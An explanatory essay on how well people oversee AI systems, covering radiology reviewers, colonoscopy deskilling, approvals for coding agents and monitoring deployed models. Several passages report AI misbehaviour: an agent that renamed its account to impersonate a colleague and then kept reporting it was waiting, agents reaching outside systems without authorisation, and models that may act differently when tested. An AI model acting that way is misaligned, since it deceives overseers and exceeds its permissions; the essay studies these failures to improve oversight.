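In the 2 per cent example, *k* has to be above about 4. A hospital could reasonably keep such a reviewer if she prevented missed bleeds, even if she also caused some unnecessary repeat scans.

Nor can a reviewer choose *h* and *f* separately. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until there seems to be enough evidence to step in. A reviewer who acts on weaker evidence corrects more errors and spoils more correct outputs. In the usual mathematical model, the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, equally wide but further along, for wrong ones. The distance between the curves represents the reviewer's skill, and the point at which she decides to act represents her caution. According to this model, the reviewer in the example could have got any of these results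 with the same skill:

| When she overrules the system | Errors corrected (*h*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| On moderate evidence | 60% | 5% | 5.7% |
| On strong evidence | 33% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Only when almost certain | 14% | 0.14% | 1.9% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Her best result is the third row, where she removes only about 7 per cent of the system's errors. To do much better, she would need clearer evidence or more skill, because being more suspicious would only move her back up the table. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, likewise warns against making users permanently suspicious of AI, because they then waste effort on checking and the joint result gets worse. He is equally worried about people who trust it too much.

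### Why reviewers miss errors

Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A radiologist examines each scan actively, so that limit doesn't directly apply, but bleeds missed by the tool are rare enough to cause a similar problem. The invented tool leaves 820 scans a month unflagged, and ten of them contain a bleed. If a dozen radiologists share the work, each sees one of these bleeds about once every five weeks. In between, they read dozens of unflagged scans that are clear, and gradually learn to expect nothing when there is no flag.

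Automation bias can lead reviewers to miss a bleed they would otherwise have seen, or to accept a false flag that the images contradict. They may do this out of caution rather than laziness, because agreeing with the system can seem less risky than overruling it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker of Brunel University imagines a doctor who has to defend overruling an AI system after a mistake.

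People may also look less carefully when they expect help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment in which readers of breast X-rays detected significantly less when they expected AI support. In a colonoscopy experiment, doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI to help them find growths.

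Time pressure makes this worse. If radiologists at the invented hospital spent one extra minute on each unflagged scan, they would need almost 14 more hours a month and would find at most ten bleeds. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and a radiologist with such a target is unlikely to spend the extra minute.

Reviewers may also lack the information they need. Gaube and colleagues separate three requirements: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. A radiologist can't adjust for a drop in the tool's sensitivity if only the safety officer sees the figures. Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial plants, where automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until operators can no longer control it, so she wanted automatic systems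 to fail in obvious ways.

Bainbridge also wrote that experienced operators may lose their skills after a long time spent only monitoring. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge was concerned that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. A radiologist who trains with a detector from her first day may likewise never learn to read scans well without one.

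### People, AI and the two together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The results below are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

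| Performance of the combination | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, on tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, on tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
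| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but an organisation interested only in the score would have done better to use the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decision tasks is statistically significant.

One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. People working with the AI therefore introduced four more errors per hundred answers than they corrected. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues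 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. This hypothesis would explain why reviewers help least where the system outperforms them.

These experiments used AI systems from before mid-2023, which are now outdated, and their participants were often crowdworkers or students. The results varied widely between experiments, and much of that variation remains unexplained. The comparison also uses the better of two noisy scores, which slightly inflates that score because it was chosen after the results were known, whereas a manager has to choose beforehand. But in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person received the AI's answer and made the final decision, which is how most organisations set up review.

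In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, published in 2026, people and AI together also did much worse than the AI alone. Newer results are more mixed in colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and software marks possible growths on the live picture. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Zhou's own hospital tried such software for three months, found no significant difference and stopped using it.

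Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that the software's benefit depended on the doctor's experience. Seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had the software and in 39.5 per cent with it. Six experienced doctors showed no significant change. Neither result can show synergy, because the software can't perform a colonoscopy by itself, so there is no result for the software alone to compare with the result for doctors using it.

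### Detection after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill also comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The centres then used the software on only some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

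Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

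Because the study is observational, something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed places for patients on the waiting list, and examinations at the four centres rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that this extra work could have led doctors to miss more. Zhou doubts that the adjustment fully removed the effects of differences between the patients in the two periods. She adds that the study lacked figures on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can affect how much they find. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, which would be expected if their early lead was partly luck.

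*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. Pedersen and colleagues have since tested for it with a different design, in which 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations in the first phase and 30.0 per cent in the last. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding one in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland, for adenomas, was 0.69.

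The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Osmani questions whether such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Doctors estimated the size of the polyps themselves, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Some doctors may also have improved with practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

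If the Polish result is real, it also affects how to read trials of AI assistance. Doctors at the four centres found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the software arrived. In the later period, they found them in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without it, so comparing only the later figures makes AI look like an improvement. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way. Zhou thinks one can't tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had also been using AI.

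### Measuring the reviewer

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a system works or that someone is checking it. If a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent of its outputs. A reviewer who changes 2 per cent of them at random without looking has the same approval rate, but she leaves 3.9 per cent of outputs wrong, even if every wrong output she changes comes out right. A lower approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful either. The reviewer who raised the error rate to 5.7 per cent approved only 94 per cent of outputs.

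Override records are more informative if the hospital later finds out who was right. That reviewer made 61 changes per 1,000 outputs: 12 corrections and 49 mistakes. A safety officer who compared her overrides with later scans or surgical findings would find that four in five were wrong. But the override record would not include the eight errors she approved.

To find those, the hospital needs a blind second review. Another radiologist reads a sample of the same scans without seeing the tool's output or the first reader's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. The sample has to include approved outputs. In the example, fewer than 1 per cent of these are wrong, so a second reader would have to check well over 100, on average, to find one error. Measuring *h* to within 10 percentage points either way requires about 92 of the system's errors, and a system that is wrong 2 per cent of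 the time makes that many in about 4,600 outputs.

Testers can avoid the wait by inserting outputs they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer corrects. Planting 92 such errors gives the same precision. They can estimate *f* from the correct outputs in the same test. As in a simulated test, the planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because a reviewer who catches false flags on obviously normal scans may still miss faint bleeds. In live use, the software would also have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

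People often proposed keeping operators alert by giving them more signals to respond to, but Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. A test that planted an error in every fiftieth output would roughly double the error rate reviewers met in the 2 per cent example, and they might respond by overruling more correct outputs. The hospital could avoid this by using old scans in a separate session, but radiologists would then know they were being tested.

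Reviewers may not pay attention even if hospitals make them document their checks, for instance by ticking a box for each region of the brain. Bainbridge had seen a similar practice in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention. She remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### What might help

Having a reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the system's helps protect her independence. If a radiologist has already written "no bleed" and is wrong, the absence of a flag can't have caused her mistake. She also keeps practising, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, who she suggested should control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Budzyń and colleagues want researchers to test whether "cognitive forcing", which includes techniques that make people think before accepting advice, protects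 against deskilling. In colonoscopy, that benefit is still a hypothesis.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output takes extra time, and it doesn't settle which is right when the reviewer and the system disagree. It is also hard to do properly with the CT tool, because when a scan jumps to the top of the worklist, the radiologist can already tell that the software flagged it. The hospital might have radiologists read the first few scans of each shift in order of arrival with the tool's results hidden, though a patient with a bleed could then wait longer.

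Showing the system's uncertainty takes less of the reviewer's time. In principle, she can use a confidence score to decide where to look harder, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly affected joint performance. This result averages over many designs, so particular displays may still work. A display can help only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. After the invented hospital changed its scanner, the tool could have missed bleeds while reporting a very low probability of bleeding, and the radiologists would have had even less reason to look again.

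Selective review uses the same uncertainty to decide which outputs a person sees. Suppose the reviewer checks only the 10 per cent of outputs about which the system is least sure, and these contain 70 per cent of its errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, she sees 100, of which 14 are wrong. With the same *h* and *f* as before, she corrects about eight of those and wrongly changes about four of the 86 correct ones. The error rate falls from 2 to 1.6 per cent, whereas checking everything raised it to 5.7 per cent. About one in seven of the outputs she checks is wrong, instead of one in fifty, which should make it easier to stay alert.

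However, six errors get through unreviewed, and they are the ones the system was most confident about. Somebody should still check a random sample of the outputs that skip review. If the selection is no better than chance, the error rate rises to about 2.4 per cent. Little direct evidence supports dividing the work in advance, either. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and the average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. At the invented hospital, a radiologist has to sign every report, so selective review could only determine which scans get a second reading.

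Better interfaces may make review more bearable, which matters because bored people stop paying attention. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a three-month study, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course. Each week they had to read and comment on at least five conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. They were unsure what counted as a good answer, and one tutor noticed having treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. Without an agreed standard, nobody could have calculated what share of errors the tutors caught.

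In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other and message students directly. They also received feedback on their comments, and the researchers used those comments to revise the assistant's instructions. The filter made the work more stimulating, and tutors liked sharing conversations. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, and the eighth reported no change.

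But the tutors still doubted that their comments made a difference. The researchers had used the comments to change the assistant only once, and concluded that a better screen can't make up for a missing link between an overseer's work and the system's behaviour. The study had no comparison group and measured the tutors' experience, so it can't show whether they caught more errors. Radiologists using the CT tool would face the same missing link if they reported wrong flags every week and never heard whether anyone had recalibrated the software.

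## Overseeing AI agents that carry out whole tasks

A radiologist who checks the CT tool judges one output at a time, with the scan in front of her. Suppose the invented hospital also buys an AI agent that takes over once she signs a report of a bleed. It looks up whether the patient takes blood thinners, asks the pharmacy to stop them, books a repeat scan, messages the neurosurgeon and writes a handover note for the ward. By the time the junior doctor overseeing it reads the note, the agent has already sent the messages, and a mistake in the first step may have made all the later ones wrong.

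Small error rates add up over a long task. If the agent takes 20 steps per patient and each has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. (This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them, so it is only a rough guide.)

An error may also occur long before its effects are visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and its visible symptom typically came much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents fail.

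In one run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It changed the name of the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone reading the log early on could have stopped the run, whereas someone who waited for the result would have learned that there was none, but not why.

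An agent's errors can also affect people who never chose to use it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems without authorisation.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

The junior doctor could oversee the hospital's agent in four ways.

| Form of oversight | What he sees | When he can intervene | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | One proposed action, often with little context | Before each action | A decision at every step, and delays while the agent waits |
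| Supervision with interruption | A running log of actions and the agent's stated reasons | During the task, after some actions have taken effect | Attention, and often a restart |
| Review of the result | The finished note, perhaps with a summary of what the agent did | After the task | Time to understand work he didn't do; some actions he can't undo |
| Limits set in advance | Permissions, instructions and perhaps a plan, but not yet the agent's work | Before the task | Time to set up; some useful actions blocked |

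The safety of approving every step depends heavily on the doctor's attention. With about 100 bleeds a month, he would have to judge 2,000 steps to find about 20 bad ones. If he caught 60 per cent of the bad steps, the share of patients affected by an error would fall from 18 to about 8 per cent. If he grew tired and caught only 20 per cent, the share would be about 15 per cent.

Limits set in advance still work when the person overseeing an agent is tired. For example, an agent without permission to delete patient records can't delete them at any hour. But somebody has to think of each limit first, and a permitted action can still be wrong for a particular patient.

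Most people who work with agents combine these methods. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents that write software. Much of this oversight took place before the agent started. Some developers listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. Others kept the default settings.

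Hardly any of the developers watched the agent while it worked. Some looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Interrupting an agent that had gone off course was of limited use, because it often stayed off course after a correction. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers relied mostly on reviewing the result, which was harder than reviewing code they had written themselves. Each time the agent fixed something, they had to reread the whole piece of code in case it had changed anything else. So they took shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier,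 after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as a necessary response to having more material than anyone can read. The developers put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other teams would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Live monitoring may matter more when an agent works for hours.

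### Approvals and interruptions

Interviews can't show how common such habits are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the agent asks for approval by default before it writes to a file or runs a command. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. It also reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without approval about 20 per cent of the time, and that this rises to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

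As with the CT tool's reviewers, a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are checking. People who switch to automatic approval may have learned to trust the agent, or they may just have found out how to turn off a default they disliked.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have stopped checking routine steps and instead watch for signs of trouble. But users who have turned approvals off also have to interrupt the agent to stop it, because they can no longer refuse a step. Interruptions could therefore increase without people becoming more vigilant. The data also don't show how many harmful actions people failed to stop.

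Anthropic's auto mode leaves some of these judgements to a classifier, which checks each action beforehand for signs of damage, such as the deletion of many files. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they soon stop reading what they approve. He also points out that the classifier would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of cases.

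### What people miss in finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a controlled test of whether people catch an agent's mistakes. (Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents against Shneiderman in 1997, is one of the authors.) In this experiment, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Each round included one task of each kind:

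- The agent's code was correct and passed the automatic checks.
- The code had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks.
- The code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the checks to pass before handing the work over, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

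One task was to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which participants rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. At the hospital, a doctor might feel sure about a handover note, and the log might show that he opened it and scrolled to the end, but he could still have missed a wrong drug.

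Participants readily recognised the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5. The table shows how far they got in their checks.

| Stage reached with a silent defect | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
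| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this route. The largest drop came between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In five cases, people had the evidence on their screens and didn't realise what it meant. Requiring reviewers to run at least one extra test would have changed little, because they usually did so anyway.

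Programming skill seemed to help participants fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Results depended even more on the defect than on the participant. Participants fixed the refund error in nine of 12 cases, but only one of 12 noticed that a timetable program merged back-to-back classes. Their average confidence was above 4 on both tasks.

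How busy people looked was a poor guide to whether they succeeded. When they fixed a silent defect, they spent 62 per cent of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it. They also took longer when they fixed it, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

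Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their ratings of confidence, at least for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. An organisation could ask reviewers how thoroughly they had checked each piece of work and look again at any with a rating that was unusually low for that reviewer. Comparing ratings between reviewers would be less useful.

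After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, but their confidence hardly changed. More of their checks addressed the requirements of the task, though they didn't check more often. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

A visible failure may sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This comparison is fragile because only six people had the correct task in between and the tasks varied in difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

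These were short exercises with planted defects, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Real projects are larger, so people have more reason to be careful but also much more to read. The 39 per cent figure applies to these defects and people and is not a general estimate of how well reviewers perform.

### When output outgrows review

Participants in the experiment had one small program to check at a time. At work, agents can produce new code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave them a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

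The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

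These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that people had a fairly fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code, although some may have read the code carefully and approved it without comment.

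The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers were good enough to replace it. But these measures count only problems that someone noticed. A silent defect of the kind Dissanayake and colleagues planted would not show up until it caused trouble, and it could take longer to find with fewer people reading the code.

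This was one company with a generous AI budget, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. Evidence from open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Whether people review code may therefore depend more on how someone works with agents than on whether AI wrote it.

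*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that developers closed most pull requests made by a person and AI together without explicitly reviewing them. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Those contributors probably know the code least well, so their work would likely need more checking.

### Review burden as a metric

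Review burden is the share of an agent's cases that a person has to check for the agent and its reviewers together to meet a set standard. It shows human work that a company misses when it counts only merged pull requests. Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different review burdens.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. READY is an evaluation method developed mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. In each audit, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and states how confident it is. The hospital accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

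Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To meet a target of 76 per cent reliability, clinicians would have to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, or 16 more hours of work if each review takes ten minutes.

This is selective review again, so the difference depends on whether an agent is less confident when it is wrong. Let *c* be the share of cases accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *b* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Reliability is then

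*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

and the review burden is 1 − *c*. Suppose two invented agents each get 800 of 1,000 cases right, and clinicians review the 300 about which each agent is least confident. Of the cases they review, 90 per cent end up right.

| | Errors among the 300 reviewed | Errors among the 700 accepted | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is informative | 150 | 50 | 92% |
| Confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 60 | 140 | 83% |

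The second arrangement couldn't reach 92 per cent even if the clinicians reviewed everything, because they get only 90 per cent right themselves.

READY chooses the threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another. The arrangement passes only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target, which makes a threshold less likely to pass by luck. But a 76 per cent target allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, and many hospitals would want a stricter one.

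The weak point is *b*, how often reviewers get a case right, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They acknowledge that the cases an agent sends for review may be unusually hard. In the invented example, if the clinicians got only 60 per cent of their 300 cases right, reliability with the informative agent would also fall to 83 per cent. READY can report the lowest value of *b* at which an arrangement still passes, and a hospital could run a user test to see whether its clinicians reach it.

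### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually erodes people's ability to do it. Problems may not show in an agent's finished work, so someone has to follow its actions as they happen. That takes sustained attention and knowledge of the task. But current agents present long, fast-moving logs and ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Overseers also lose practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge warned plant operators would.

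They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in further training. If tired users approve summaries that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, which make careful review even less likely. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings shows that something similar can happen with a chatbot, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop for agents as a risk and give no measurements of it. The evidence that using AI erodes skill is also mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed.

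Others think people can supervise well by doing so selectively. Anthropic's 2026 report, as quoted on jc-aiwiki, a website of notes on AI, argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. The developers who interrupt more as they approve less may already be supervising selectively. Agents can also ask for help. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an AI Agent Economy blog post about Anthropic's report, says that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. However, Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in rules that let it run with fewer stops.

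Mitchell and colleagues don't want people to approve everything either. They propose limits on what an agent may do without permission, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement. They also suggest that agents group related changes for review, and that organisations give overseers breaks and regular practice at doing the work themselves. The two sides disagree more about whether people will know when to check an agent's work.

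One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at finding defects in the second round, which suggests that some adaptation is possible. But they had seen their results between rounds, and people who never discover their mistakes don't get that feedback.

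Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but they dispute another objection, that these will solve the problem, because people have to read them and an explanation can itself be wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support this, since some participants had evidence of the defect on their screens and still missed it.

Selective supervision should work best where errors are visible or reversible, or where the agent's confidence falls when it is wrong. The invented hospital could let its agent book scans freely, because staff can cancel them, but require approval before it asks the pharmacy to stop a drug. The junior doctor would then review at most about 100 requests a month instead of 2,000. He should still compare a random sample of finished handover notes with the patients' records. If a note wrongly says that a patient takes no blood thinners, the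 agent will never ask to stop them, so the doctor won't catch the error by reviewing requests.

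## Monitoring an AI system in use

The hospital can monitor the agent by having a junior doctor check a random sample of its handover notes every week. It needs to do this even if the agent did well in tests, because things change after release. New users may ask for things that no tester tried, or the hospital may buy a different scanner. The provider may also update the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, so that the old test results describe a model no longer in use.

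Because language models vary their answers, some of their faults are too rare for tests to catch reliably. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 answers has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 500 answers. A service that gives 100,000 answers a day will produce it about 20 times.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) mentions the resulting suspicion that such models behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. If they do, a larger test of the same kind won't reveal the difference. Records of real use might, although a model could also change its behaviour if it detects the monitoring.

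### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's announcement of 9 March 2026, *New Report*, describes AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space". Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies them to the invented hospital.

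| Category | Question | What the hospital might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Sensitivity and false alarms, for each scanner |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Scans that never reach the server; minutes from scan to flag |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often radiologists overrule flags, and whether they understand "not processed" |
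| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to alter images or the worklist |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Use on patients outside the approved purpose |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of patients wait longer at every hospital that uses the tool |

CAISI's staff drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, had three language models sort the papers' abstracts, and used the results to revise the draft. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops with more than 250 participants from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. They expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks into the six categories and into lists of gaps, barriers and open questions.

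Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and covered a wider range of problems than any other category. Rao and colleagues think this could mean the subject is relatively underexplored. (Security got more attention in the papers than in the workshops.) The inference is indirect, because CAISI's own experts chose the papers that the search started from, and another starting set might have given different proportions. Still, participants had specific questions about how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system, who its users are, and what those users want from it. At the invented hospital, radiologists could gradually stop looking closely at unflagged scans while the tool's sensitivity stayed at 90 per cent for years, so a chart of that sensitivity would not reveal the change.

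### From a log to an alert

Monitoring the CT tool's accuracy takes five steps. The software logs each case, someone draws a sample, experts establish the right answers, an analyst compares the results with a baseline, and an alert goes out if the difference is too large.

The log should record the scanner, the software version, the tool's score, whether a flag reached the radiologist's screen, and what the final report said. Without the version number, nobody could tell whether a rise in errors followed an update. Without the score, a bleed that the tool located but rated too low to flag would look the same in the log as one it overlooked. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025) shows such near misses, small bleeds that a detector located but scored below its cut-off of 0.5.

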